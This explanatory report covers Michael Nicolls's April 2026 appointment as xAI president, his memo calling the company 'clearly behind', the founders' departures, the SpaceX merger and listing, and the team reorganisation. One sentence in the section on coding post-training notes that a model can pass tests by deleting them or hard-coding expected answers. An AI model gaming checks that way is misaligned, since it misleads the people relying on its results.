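# Michael Nicolls's appointment as xAI president and his April 2026 memo calling the company "clearly behind"

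## xAI, its merger with SpaceX and the departure of its founders

Michael Nicolls is a senior vice president of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, where he runs the Starlink satellite internet service. In April 2026 Business Insider reported that he had also become president of xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company, and had told its staff in a memo that it was "clearly behind" its competitors. By then SpaceX had owned xAI for a little over two months, and none of Musk's eleven co-founders still worked at xAI.

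Musk started xAI in March 2023 and announced it that July. He recruited the founding team from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Tesla, according to heise online's *xAI*. Some already had large reputations. Jimmy Ba co-wrote the 2014 paper on Adam, a method for adjusting a model during training. The paper has more than 95,000 citations, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, came from Google DeepMind.

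The company's main product is Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot built on them. xAI first released Grok in November 2023, and users of Musk's social network X can call it up in their posts. Its chief rivals are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). By early 2026, much of the competition was over coding. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and correct software, had many paying users, and xAI had nothing comparable.

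### How companies train and run a model

A language model such as Grok consists of a very long list of numbers, which training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model. The model predicts what comes next, and after each batch the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

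Post-training makes the model useful. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Code suits this method well because a computer can run it and check whether it works.

Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. All three kinds of work happen on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. A GPU that is answering users' questions is not training the next model, so a company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them, and it can also rent some out. xAI keeps its chips at two sites in the Memphis area, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The Next Web put Colossus 1 at more than 200,000 GPUs in March 2026, one of the largest collections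 in the world, so xAI was not short of hardware that spring.

### Two mergers

xAI bought X before becoming part of SpaceX. The deal took effect on 28 March 2025, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing. Fortune (2026) gives the price as $33 billion, all in stock, while IFR, a capital-markets magazine, gives it as $45 billion. The higher figure includes X's debt of about $12 billion, which xAI took on.

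In January 2026 Tesla, Musk's car company, revealed that it had put $2 billion into xAI as part of a $20 billion funding round. On 2 February SpaceX bought xAI, paying entirely in shares. xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each share they held, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion.

Musk's stated reason for the merger was to put data centres in orbit. *Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale* (Condon and O'Brien, 2026) takes its title from his argument that AI's growth would have to move into space, and that a rocket company could put it there. This only weakly explains the timing, since SpaceX's prospectus expects the first such satellites in 2028 at the earliest. Money was the more immediate concern. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden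 xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. SpaceX made about $8 billion a year in profit, according to IFR, and was about to raise far more from the public. One xAI investor told IFR that a company dependent on constant fundraising would suddenly have "a lot of access to capital".

### The February plan and the March rebuild

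Within ten days of the purchase Musk reorganised xAI. He presented the plan at a staff meeting, which Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) places on Wednesday 11 February and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Unveils xAI Overhaul, Lunar AI Ambitions* on the evening before, and he posted the 45-minute recording on X. There would be four areas, and Reuters' *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* (2026) gave the head of each:

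- Aman Madaan took the main Grok model and its voice product.
- Manuel Kroiss, a founder, took coding models, along with the infrastructure for machine learning.
- Guodong Zhang, also a founder, took Imagine, which generates images and video.
- Toby Pohlen, a third founder, took Macrohard, a project to build AI agents that could do the work of an entire software company.

Executives called coding a priority, and Musk said he expected Grok's coding model to be "state of the art" within two to three months.

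Some employees lost their jobs in this reorganisation, and others resigned around the same time. In *X-odus*, Nolan (2026) counted two founders and at least six other researchers who had announced their exits within a few weeks.

The plan lasted about a month. Pohlen left weeks after his appointment, and xAI reportedly paused Macrohard. On 13 March the Financial Times reported a further wave of job cuts. Musk had brought in "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla to audit xAI's staff, and they had dismissed several people whose work they judged inadequate. *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (Babu, 2026), a Reuters summary of the account, linked the cuts to Musk's dissatisfaction with the coding product. According to two people familiar with the decision, Musk blamed Zhang for the product's problems and took away his main duties. This is slightly odd, because the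 February plan had given coding to Kroiss, and the published accounts do not explain it.

On Thursday 12 March, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt "from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). He compared the rebuild to an earlier overhaul of Tesla. The next day he apologised to the "many talented people" whom xAI had turned down for a job or even an interview, and said he would go back through the old applications. At a conference the same month, he said xAI should catch up with its competitors in coding, and pass them, by about the middle of the year. In February he had expected this by May at the latest.

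### Counting the founders

Reports of the departures disagree on how many founders xAI had. Gizmodo's *Ahead of the SpaceX IPO, xAI Has Now Shed All 11* counts twelve including Musk, as does Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*. Babu writes that twelve co-founders "helped Musk" set the company up, which would make thirteen. The correct total is twelve, because there are only eleven names besides Musk's.

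The confusion over the number of founders affects any fraction given for how many have left. When Nolan wrote on 11 February that half the founding team had gone, six of twelve, he had to be counting Musk. Without Musk, six of the eleven people he had recruited had left. In mid-March everyone agreed that two remained, Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, but the number gone was nine or ten, depending on whether the count started from eleven or twelve.

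| Founder | Work at xAI or background | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | Mid-2024, for OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Formerly at Google | February 2025 |
| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025, to start a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | Formerly at Microsoft | January 2026, for health reasons |
| Tony Wu | Reasoning team | 9 February 2026 |
| Jimmy Ba | Research and safety | 10 February 2026 |
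| Toby Pohlen | Macrohard | By mid-March 2026 |
| Zihang Dai | Research | Week of 9 March 2026 |
| Guodong Zhang | Imagine | 12 March 2026 |
| Manuel Kroiss | Pre-training, then also coding | March 2026 |
| Ross Nordeen | Musk's "right-hand operator" | 27 March 2026 |

Founders began leaving xAI well before its merger with SpaceX. Mathews (2024) reported Kosic's exit in June 2024, and three more had followed him by the end of January 2026. But seven of the eleven left between 9 February and 27 March.

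### Planned change or flight

Musk suggested in February that he had let some of the founders go because xAI had outgrown them. He told a staff meeting that some people are "better suited for the early stages of a company" than for the later ones. On X he wrote that a fast-growing company has to change its structure, and that this had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people".

Former employees gave The Verge a different account. One who had left earlier in the year, quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*, said the company was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and that its teams worked very fast but never produced a clear advance on what OpenAI or Anthropic had released. In The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, former staff also say they were disillusioned by Grok's sexual content and the lack of safety standards. The Financial Times also cited burnout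 under Musk's "extremely hardcore" work demands and better offers from rivals. Most of these people are anonymous and some may have had grievances, but their main complaint, that xAI kept trailing, is close to what Musk conceded in March.

His February account is hard to reconcile with his promotions. Three of the four heads he had just chosen were gone by the end of March, and a manager who is replacing early-stage people with late-stage ones does not usually put the early-stage people in charge first. The March statement also differs from the February explanation, since a company that has outgrown its founders was presumably built well enough to grow.

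Reporters' accounts of individual founders do not fit The Next Web's claim that every one of them chose to leave. Zhang had lost his main duties before he went. Nordeen, according to Kay (2026), in *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk*, abruptly lost access to the company's systems and disappeared from a group chat that included Musk and hundreds of engineers. Ba resigned, reportedly amid tension over demands for better models, and Yang was ill. The Next Web also concluded that xAI's problems were organisational, since it had plenty of money and chips, and that may well be right. Staff turnover was high at all the AI companies that year, as Nolan noted, although she thought the scale at xAI unusual. Most likely, Musk pushed some founders out and others had had enough, in large part because Grok was not catching up.

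### Why the share listing raised the stakes

xAI's troubles mattered beyond Musk, his staff and a small group of backers because SpaceX, with which it had merged, was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly as early as June. The listing looked likely to be the largest ever. Gizmodo reported an expected valuation of about $1.75 trillion and a plan to raise up to $80 billion.

The February deal valued xAI at a fifth of the combined company. Investors who wanted a stake in the rockets and Starlink would have to buy into Grok and X as well. IFR also expected some of the proceeds from the share sale to go towards xAI's data centres. xAI's inability to keep its researchers or match its rivals' products was therefore a risk to every buyer of SpaceX shares, including those with no interest in AI.

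No independent buyer had set xAI's price. Musk controlled both companies, and the prospectus treats the deal as one between "entities under common control". The nearest outside check was the January funding round, which valued xAI at roughly $230 billion, but a tenth of the money raised came from Tesla, which Musk also runs. Tesla shareholders were suing him over that investment for breach of fiduciary duty, the obligation of a company's managers to put its interests before their own. The Next Web judged that Musk's admission in March that xAI needed rebuilding had strengthened their case, because Tesla had paid $2 billion for a stake in it.

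New shareholders would have little power to change anything after buying. According to the prospectus, shares offered to the public carry one vote each, while a second class carries ten, and Musk would be able to decide the outcome of shareholder votes. Investors who doubted xAI's management could decline to buy or pay less, which gave SpaceX a strong reason to show before June that someone had taken charge of xAI.

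At the start of April it was not clear who that would be. Besides the founders, xAI had lost its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering over the year to February, and X had had no chief executive since Linda Yaccarino left in July 2025. xAI became SpaceXAI on 6 July 2026. In October it became SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", as Constantin reported in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (2026).

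## What the memo said and what Nicolls was appointed to do

Michael Nicolls became president of xAI less than two weeks after the last of Musk's co-founders left. Business Insider reported the appointment on 8 April 2026 in *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, along with a memo in which Nicolls told staff who would lead the engineering teams. Business Insider had seen the memo but did not publish it, and parts of the story came from anonymous sources, so some of the story's claims are better supported than others.

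| Claim | Business Insider's evidence |
|---|---|
| xAI is "clearly behind" its competitors | The memo, quoted |
| The training performance of xAI's computing power is "embarrassingly low" | The memo, quoted |
| xAI plans to improve that performance significantly in the next two months | The memo, paraphrased |
| The changes take effect immediately, and staff will get job titles that describe their work better | The memo, paraphrased |
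| xAI is taking action to catch up as quickly as possible | A paraphrase of Nicolls |
| Nicolls is president of xAI | One person with knowledge of the change |
| SpaceX and Tesla engineers have come to xAI's Palo Alto office to help | People with knowledge of the issue |
| xAI has recently cut several of its recruiters | People with knowledge of the cuts |

An xAI spokesperson did not immediately respond to Business Insider's request for comment, so the story ran without the company's confirmation or denial.

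The story quotes only four of Nicolls's words, "clearly behind" and "embarrassingly low". Everything else is the reporter's wording, including "as quickly as possible", which is easy to mistake for a quotation. Some secondary accounts say Nicolls wrote that xAI "clearly lags" its rivals, but this is a rewording. The story's main text leaves it slightly unclear where he used the phrase "clearly behind", but Business Insider's summary line places it "in a memo sent to staff".

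Nicolls called xAI "clearly behind" its competitors. He used "embarrassingly low" to describe how much useful work the company's chips did while training a model, not the quality of Grok's answers, although poor use of the chips would slow any attempt to improve those answers.

A second outlet's reporting supports the memo's existence. The Information, a technology news site, later reported that xAI was using only about 11% of its chips' computing power in training, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. It noted that Business Insider had already reported on that memo. If both outlets meant the same document, Nicolls gave his staff at least one figure that Business Insider left out.

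The evidence for his title was weaker, since it came from one anonymous person. But a month later The Information published a chart of more than 50 executives at SpaceX and xAI, updated on 7 May, with a note that Nicolls was "now in charge of xAI". This supports the claim that he was running the company, but doesn't confirm his exact title.

### How far to trust the memo, and what is missing from it

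An internal memo is fairly good evidence of what a manager thinks. Nicolls was writing to people who knew the company's products and could tell if he was exaggerating. SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares, which gave him no reason to invent bad news about part of the business. But a new manager has some reason to describe the situation he inherited as bad, because any later progress will look better by comparison.

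Musk, too, had admitted in March that xAI needed rebuilding, and he said something similar in August, when SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a maker of AI coding software. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) summarises an account in The Information, based on five anonymous insiders, of Musk's first address to all of Cursor's staff. He reportedly told them that SpaceX and Tesla were dominant in their industries while xAI had "fallen behind", and that he was not used to losing. The view that xAI was "clearly behind" was therefore not unusual inside the company, but the April memo was new in that the person responsible for fixing the problem had put it in writing.

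The full text of the memo is not public, so it is hard to judge what Nicolls thought xAI was behind in. He could have meant the underlying models, the number of paying customers, or coding, where Musk had admitted a problem. Business Insider mentions OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as xAI's rivals for background, but does not say the memo named them.

The two-month aim is vague as well. Counted from 8 April, the two months ended in early June, around the time SpaceX hoped to list its shares. A plan to improve something "significantly" is hard to check without a known starting point and target. Going from 11% to 15% would be a large relative gain, but xAI's chips would still be doing less than a sixth of the work they were capable of. Business Insider did not print a precise target, and Nicolls may not have set one.

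It is also unclear how Nicolls explained the poor performance. Faulty equipment, badly written software and teams competing for the same chips would each need a different remedy, so knowing which he blamed would make it much easier to judge whether two months was realistic. It is not known how much of the plan was his. He announced the new team leaders, but Musk may have chosen some or all of them.

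### The goal of matching Claude

According to a May Bloomberg report, Nicolls had written that the near-term goal was to "match performance of Claude", Anthropic's family of models.

Business Insider's report on the April memo did not include this line. The outlet quoted little of the memo and may have left the line out, but that would be slightly odd, because a SpaceX executive naming the rival product that xAI had to equal is at least as newsworthy as his saying that it was behind. It seems a little more likely that the line came from a separate message to staff, and without the full texts it is safer to treat the line and the memo as different statements.

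Claude was a natural target because of its strength in coding. In Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026), published two weeks after the Business Insider story, people familiar with the matter said that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective. Some xAI staff were writing code with Claude and other competing products. These employees could use Grok freely and had good reason to please their employer, so their preference is strong evidence that Grok was behind, at least in programming.

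The goal was also more modest than Musk's. Musk wanted xAI to pass its competitors in coding, whereas Nicolls wrote only of drawing level.

Even the goal of matching Claude kept changing, because Anthropic kept releasing new models. According to a Bloomberg report from the summer, summarised in LNT's *Chaos at xAI*, each major update from Anthropic became a new benchmark for Grok, and teams raced to equal it. Some of xAI's Slack channels had Claude's name in their titles.

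Everyone understands a goal like this, engineers can test for it, and a competitor has already shown that it is possible. But it lets the competitor decide what the staff work on. A team that starts over with every release from Anthropic may get faster at following without ever getting ahead, as one former employee had already complained.

### From atmospheric radar to Starlink

Nicolls had a long technical career before joining xAI, but not in AI. He has three electrical engineering degrees from Cornell University, including a doctorate, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Michael Nicolls*, his US government biography as SpaceX's representative on a space advisory committee. The Org's *Michael Nicolls* lists a research post in 2006 at Arecibo, the observatory in Puerto Rico, followed by almost ten years at the research institute SRI International. There he developed radars and small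 satellites for studying the upper atmosphere and the ionosphere, the electrically charged region high above the Earth. He also managed research programmes, according to AIAA's *Michael Nicolls Founder, Chief Technical Officer LeoLabs*, a speaker biography from an aerospace conference.

He then co-founded LeoLabs, which uses radar to track objects in orbit, and became its chief technical officer. He probably joined SpaceX in November 2020 and was promoted later. The Org lists him as vice president for Starlink engineering from that month, but it also lists two more junior Starlink posts before that one, and the AIAA biography still had him at LeoLabs for an event in 2020. By early 2026 he was senior vice president for Starlink, according to MWC Barcelona's *Michael Nicolls*.

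Nicolls's teams develop Starlink's satellites, customer terminals and ground equipment, write the software that runs the network, and operate the satellites in orbit. Starlink had about 10.3 million subscribers in 164 countries in the first quarter of 2026, and more than 9,600 satellites deployed, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. It brought in nearly 70% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025.

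Nicolls ran Starlink's engineering during most of its growth, and few managers have overseen a technical system that expanded so fast. He shares the credit for that growth, because Starlink already had satellites in orbit when he arrived and depends on SpaceX rockets that other people build and fly.

### What he could decide

No published account fully describes the president's job, but Nicolls's actions suggest that he had authority over the whole engineering organisation. He named the people who would lead pre-training, post-training, products, data and infrastructure, and put the changes into effect immediately. Several of the new leaders came from SpaceX, including the director of Starlink software, who took charge of data. Nicolls also told staff that their job titles would change.

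xAI badly needed someone with that authority. According to Business Insider, the company's structure had been in almost constant flux since the founders began leaving, and at times Musk had dozens of people reporting directly to him. Musk was also running SpaceX and Tesla, so he can have had little time for each of them. A president could take over most of those reporting lines and settle ordinary disputes without waiting for him.

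More senior SpaceX executives handled other parts of xAI's management. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president and chief operating officer, oversaw xAI, and Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, was responsible for the finances. xAI's finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, left in April. Nicolls therefore had a narrower job than the president of an independent company, who would normally have a say in raising and spending money.

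He also seems to have kept his old job. Business Insider described him as Starlink's senior vice president who had "taken on" the new title, and The Information still gave his SpaceX title in May. Starlink was SpaceX's main source of revenue and needed attention in the months before the share sale. Nicolls would therefore have had to split his time between two companies, while xAI's owner already had too many to run.

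Musk remained in control. He held 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX, according to Morningstar, and he continued to intervene in the AI business. In August he explained to Cursor's staff why he had bought their company. The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out* reported that in September he replaced several of the people in charge of building data centres. Nicolls could reorganise teams and set their targets, but Musk might change those arrangements.

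### Whether a satellite executive could run an AI laboratory

Whether Nicolls was a sensible choice depends mostly on why Grok trailed. If xAI had able researchers and plenty of chips but kept wasting both through bad organisation, it needed a good manager. If it did not know how to build a better model, it needed people with new ideas and a leader they would want to work for.

There is a lot of evidence that xAI was badly organised, which does not take a researcher to fix. The Information put xAI's stock at around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, one of the largest among AI developers, so the company's difficulty was using them well. Staff had been through a failed reorganisation since February, and some had to compete with dozens of colleagues for Musk's attention.

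Nicolls's Starlink experience is also relevant to managing chips. Training a large model means spreading one calculation over many thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, so a single faulty chip or slow connection can hold up all the others. Engineers have to find faults quickly, route work around them and write software that can handle future ones. Starlink's engineers do comparable work with thousands of satellites they cannot reach to repair. The comparison is loose, because a satellite network does not have to wait for its slowest satellite, but the habits of measurement and maintenance should carry over.

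The argument against Nicolls is that AI research is less predictable than satellite engineering. An engineer designing a satellite antenna can usually say in advance what it must do and roughly how long it will take to build, but someone trying to make a model better at reasoning often can't. Many experiments fail, and it takes judgement to know which to stop and which deserve more chips. Nicolls had directed research, but his biographies list no work on AI, so he would have had to rely on others for that judgement. He had put experienced people in charge of the main stages of training, among them Devendra Chaplot, a former researcher at Facebook and Thinking Machines Lab, who took over pre-training. That answers part of the objection, but it doesn't help much when two of them disagree about where the chips should go and Nicolls has to choose.

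In February, before Nicolls arrived, the trade publication SatNews (2026) reported complaints from xAI engineers who had stayed after the merger. They said that the rigid milestones SpaceX used for Starlink and for Starship, its largest rocket, were replacing the exploratory way in which AI researchers work. These complaints were about SpaceX's influence in general, but putting a Starlink executive in charge was unlikely to reassure the engineers. Their objection is weaker for work such as getting more out of the chips, where a two-month deadline is reasonable because engineers can measure the result every day. It is stronger for research that needs a new idea, which a two-month deadline is unlikely to produce.

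Researchers kept leaving. The Information later reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok, besides the founders, had left since the February purchase. Meta and Thinking Machines hired some of them. This is the most serious evidence against the choice of Nicolls, but it is less conclusive than it looks because the total includes both resignations and dismissals and starts two months before he became president. Blaming him would require knowing how many valued people left after April and why, which the published figure does not include.

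A president in Nicolls's position could not have fixed all the problems that departing staff gave as reasons for leaving. The Verge's *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* reports complaints about sexual content and safety. These were about what xAI should make, so better management of chips would not have resolved them. Nicolls could perhaps have argued for a different policy, but there is no public sign that Musk had asked him to set one.

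A Bloomberg report from the summer, as summarised by LNT, described Musk relying on trusted Starlink executives to stabilise xAI while the company's leadership and priorities were still changing. If stability was the main thing Nicolls could offer, he had not yet delivered it.

Grok did improve. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuckerberg claw back into AI race with new model momentum* reported that Grok 4.6 performed similarly to the top models and that SpaceX was back in the elite of AI companies. This is the best evidence in Nicolls's favour, since it came four months after he took over a company that he had called clearly behind. It is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to him. Axios also pointed to Musk's heavy spending on talent, infrastructure and acquisitions, which would have helped any competent president. Musk's remarks to Cursor's staff that month suggest that he did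 not think the race was won, though he may have been thinking mainly of coding, which was Cursor's business, or trying to motivate a new team.

Nicolls looks well suited to the problem with the chips but only partly suited to the problem with Grok. He could make it easier for good researchers to do their work, but he could give them little reason to stay if they disliked the company's direction or had a better offer.

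Musk does not seem to have had such doubts. In September he replaced the data-centre managers with executives from SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, after concerns about civil engineering. The case for SpaceX's people is much easier to make for that job, because many of them had spent years building large, complicated structures quickly.

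## How the engineering teams were reorganised and restaffed

Nicolls's April memo put eleven people in charge of nine engineering teams. In February Musk had divided xAI by product, with separate heads for the main Grok model, coding, images and Macrohard. Nicolls divided it mainly by stage of production, so that each new version of Grok would pass from team to team on its way to users. Business Insider named all the leaders but described most of their jobs in a line or less, so the inputs and outputs in this table are the usual ones for such teams at an AI company, not details from the memo.

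| Team | Leader | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Matt Monson | Web pages, books, code, posts on X | A clean, sorted training set |
| Pre-training | Devendra Chaplot | The training set | A base model |
| Model factory and tooling | Aman Madaan | Researchers' plans for experiments | Completed training runs and test results |
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | Aditya Gupta | The base model, example answers, tasks with a way to score them | A model that follows instructions |
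| Grok Code post-training | Beibin Li | The base model, programming tasks | A model that writes and corrects software |
| Video and image training | Xuhui Jia and Yukun Zhu | Pictures and video with descriptions | The models behind Grok Imagine |
| Products | Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsburg | Finished models | Apps and services, and records of how people use them |
| Physical infrastructure | Jake Palmer | Buildings, power, cooling, chips | Working machines |
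| Compute infrastructure | Daniel Dueri | Working machines | A cluster on which the other teams can run jobs |

### From raw data to a finished model

A data team starts with far more text than it will use. Its programs remove duplicates and junk, split the rest into tokens (words or pieces of words) and set the mixture, such as the share of code. They also remove the questions the company will later use to test the model, because a model trained on the answers will score well without being more capable. Pre-training needs a steady supply of this data, because thousands of GPUs stand idle if the next batch is late. It also needs an exact record of the mixture, or nobody can work out why one version of Grok writes better code than another.

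Monson, who was given the data job, had run Starlink's software, so he presumably knew a lot about moving large amounts of data reliably. Judging which data will make a model better at programming is a different skill. In March, according to a Financial Times report cited by Futurism, xAI staff were already worried that weak training data was the reason Grok lagged far behind Claude Code and Codex. If they were right, Monson's job was one of the most important in the new organisation.

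Chaplot's pre-training team turns the data into a base model. The training program measures the model's errors as a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that came next. The loss falls fairly predictably as the model and the training set grow, so a team can train several small models, plot their losses and estimate a large model's loss before using months of chip time to train it. Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is how many adjustable numbers the model has and D is how many tokens it trains on. Doubling both quadruples the computation, and the head of pre-training has to decide how to divide a fixed amount of it between a larger model and more training data.

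Post-training needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows. Suppose the model gets 16 attempts at each programming problem. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of working, about four problems in five will produce at least one success to learn from. If the chance is one in a thousand, fewer than one problem in fifty will, and almost all the computation is wasted. A weak base model therefore limits what even a very good post-training team can do.

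Gupta's team handled general post-training for Grok, and Li, who had worked at Microsoft and Meta, led post-training for Grok Code. A typical coding task is a software project with a fault and a set of tests that the corrected version must pass. The tests have to be hard to cheat, because a model can also pass by deleting a test or writing the expected answer into the code. The product team then needs a model that behaves consistently and is fast and cheap enough to sell, along with an honest account of where it fails.

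Jia, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Zhu ran a parallel operation for images and video, which needed its own data and models. In November, SpaceX laid off most of the people who worked on Imagine, the image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

Madaan's model factory served all of the training teams. According to Business Insider, it worked on the infrastructure, data pipelines and training workflows used to develop models. Good shared tools let researchers start testing an idea the same day and compare the results fairly with earlier experiments. When each team writes its own tools, two teams can get different results from the same model because they tested it differently.

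All of this depends on the chips, which Palmer's team had to provide with buildings, electricity and cooling. Dueri's team had to link them into one cluster, share it among the other teams and find faults before they stopped a training run. Business Insider connects the phrase "embarrassingly low" with the compute team, so Dueri was largely responsible for fixing the problem that Nicolls described most harshly. He was a director of software engineering at SpaceX. The Information described September's change of data-centre managers as a change to SpaceX's team, so it may not have affected Palmer.

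Milich and Ginsburg, who had both joined from Cursor in March, ran the product team at the end of the reorganisation. A product team sells the finished models and also collects evidence about them. If thousands of users reject the same kind of answer, the data and post-training teams know what to work on next. A company with few business customers gets little of this evidence, which makes it harder to improve the product enough to win more.

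Business Insider lists the main Grok model, voice and Imagine as the products under Milich and Ginsburg. It leaves out Grok Code, which is strange because both men came from a company that makes coding software, though they may have managed it anyway. It also leaves out Macrohard, but xAI had already cut part of that team.

### Stages instead of products

Dividing an organisation by product makes it clear who is responsible. The head of a coding product can choose its data, training and design together, and is answerable if programmers dislike the result. Decisions are quick because few need another team's consent. The drawback is waste, since each product needs its own people who understand training, and there are not many of them. Each head also wants as many chips as possible and has little reason to spend time on tools that would mainly help the others.

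Dividing the engineers by stage puts all the pre-training specialists in one team, where they can build a single base model for every product. Another team maintains the cluster and can improve it for everybody. Outsiders are also easier to bring in, because someone who has run a large computer network can take over compute infrastructure without knowing how to design a language model.

However, this division of work weakens responsibility for the product. If Grok kept failing on large software projects in April, the cause could have been Monson's data, Chaplot's base model, Li's training tasks or the product itself. Each leader could have met his own targets while the product stayed poor. Nicolls was the lowest-ranking person with authority over all of them, and he was also running Starlink.

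Both structures had exceptions. In February Kroiss was responsible for machine-learning infrastructure as well as coding, and in April coding and images kept their own training teams. The product structure also hadn't made responsibility as clear as it should have. Business Insider names Kroiss as the leader of Grok Code, but 字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), a Chinese article about the engineers who stayed at xAI, credits Guodong Zhang, Zihang Dai and other early staff with Grok Code and Imagine. The Financial Times had reported that Musk blamed Zhang for the coding product, so it seems quite possible that several people shared the work and that the official chart was only a rough guide to who did what.

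Dividing teams by stage rather than by product was probably the better choice for xAI in April. Its language products could share one base model, all its teams shared the same chips, and the poor use of those chips was hurting every product. A company with a strong model and several unpopular apps would have had more reason to divide by product. But an organisation built around one base model depends heavily on the people who build that model, and xAI was losing researchers.

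### Who left and who stayed

Madaan, the last of the four heads from February, gave up the main Grok model and voice, which went to Milich and Ginsburg. SpaceX managers took over data and compute infrastructure, and the two recruits from Cursor took over products. The people put in charge of training have AI backgrounds, at least those whose backgrounds Business Insider reports.

This was a reasonable way to use the people available, because SpaceX had plenty of engineers who could run big systems but no obvious supply of people who could design a base model. So xAI could replace a departing infrastructure engineer with someone from inside the group, but had to compete with Meta, Anthropic and other companies to replace a departing researcher.

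More than 50 researchers and engineers had left xAI by mid-May, according to a report by The Information cited in *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit* (Ashraf, 2026). Meta had hired at least eleven people from xAI since February, Thinking Machines Lab at least seven and Anthropic at least two over the year. Some of the rest had joined other leading AI companies or started their own.

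The loss was clearly large, but these figures don't give an exact percentage. xAI had about 200 researchers late in 2025, while the 50 people who left include engineers as well as researchers, and the company was hiring in the meantime. Chaplot, for instance, arrived in March and had once worked at Thinking Machines, which was now recruiting from xAI.

The losses in pre-training matter most, since every later stage depends on the base model. Briefs' *Musk's Newly Renamed SpaceXAI Has Lost Over 50 Researchers Since February* (2026), which also draws on The Information, reports that the pre-training team had shrunk to "a handful of people". That phrase is too vague to support the claim sometimes drawn from it, that fewer than five were left.

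A handful of people is a small core pre-training team for a company with hundreds of thousands of GPUs. At some companies the pre-training team also prepares the data, writes the training software and keeps the cluster running, but Nicolls had divided the work so that other teams at xAI did these jobs. The core team could therefore be small without everything stopping. Still, a few people can run only so many experiments, and if one of them falls ill or leaves, the company may lose the only person who understands some part of the model.

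The claim that the head of post-training also left has weaker support. Ashraf lists the leaders of teams working on coding, Grok voice and world models, which predict how a scene will change over time, among the early May departures, but not the leader of general post-training. The April organisation had a separate post-training team for Grok Code, so someone repeating the news could easily turn a departing head of coding into a departing "head of post-training". This evidence is not enough to say that Gupta left.

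The confirmed departures were serious because they included the leader of coding, the product Musk cared most about, within about a month of the reorganisation. Ashraf also cites extreme overwork as a likely reason for the exits. The reorganisation would not in itself have reduced working hours, and a two-month deadline for better chip performance may well have increased them.

Some experienced people stayed. 字母榜 named seven of them in mid-June, including Ronghang Hu, Long Zhao and Bill Yuchen Lin. Its article is about Chinese engineers, so the list is not complete. The article also points to the shares as a reason for staying. SpaceX's listing that month made more than 4,400 current and former employees millionaires on paper, and xAI's staff could now hold shares with a public market price. An engineer who disliked the new management might sensibly have waited for the listing before deciding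 whether to leave.

The effects of the departures were not immediately visible in xAI's releases. At the start of July, two months after the leader of Grok voice left, SpaceX introduced a tool that let small businesses set up an AI to answer customers' phone calls. The Information noted that other companies already sold such products, but the release showed that the team could still function without its former leader. Pre-training is harder to judge by releases, because a base model may reach users many months after its designers have left.

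### Starlink staff and the search for better data

In June xAI gave another data job to someone from Starlink. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that Jack Garabedian, an engineer at SpaceX since 2021, would take over the human data team from Diego Pasini. Bloomberg cited an internal note dated 8 June. It describes Pasini as college-aged. He had been at xAI for a year and a half, and Daily Tribune's *xAI shakes up Grok leadership* (2026) says he had run the team for that whole time.

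Garabedian did not take over training the model itself, though the headline makes the job sound like Chaplot's or Gupta's. The human data team consists of hundreds of experts in subjects such as finance and science. People in such teams write good answers, compare the model's answers and explain what is wrong with them. Post-training uses the results as examples and scores. A tax accountant, for example, can spot a mistake in a tax answer that automatic tests would miss.

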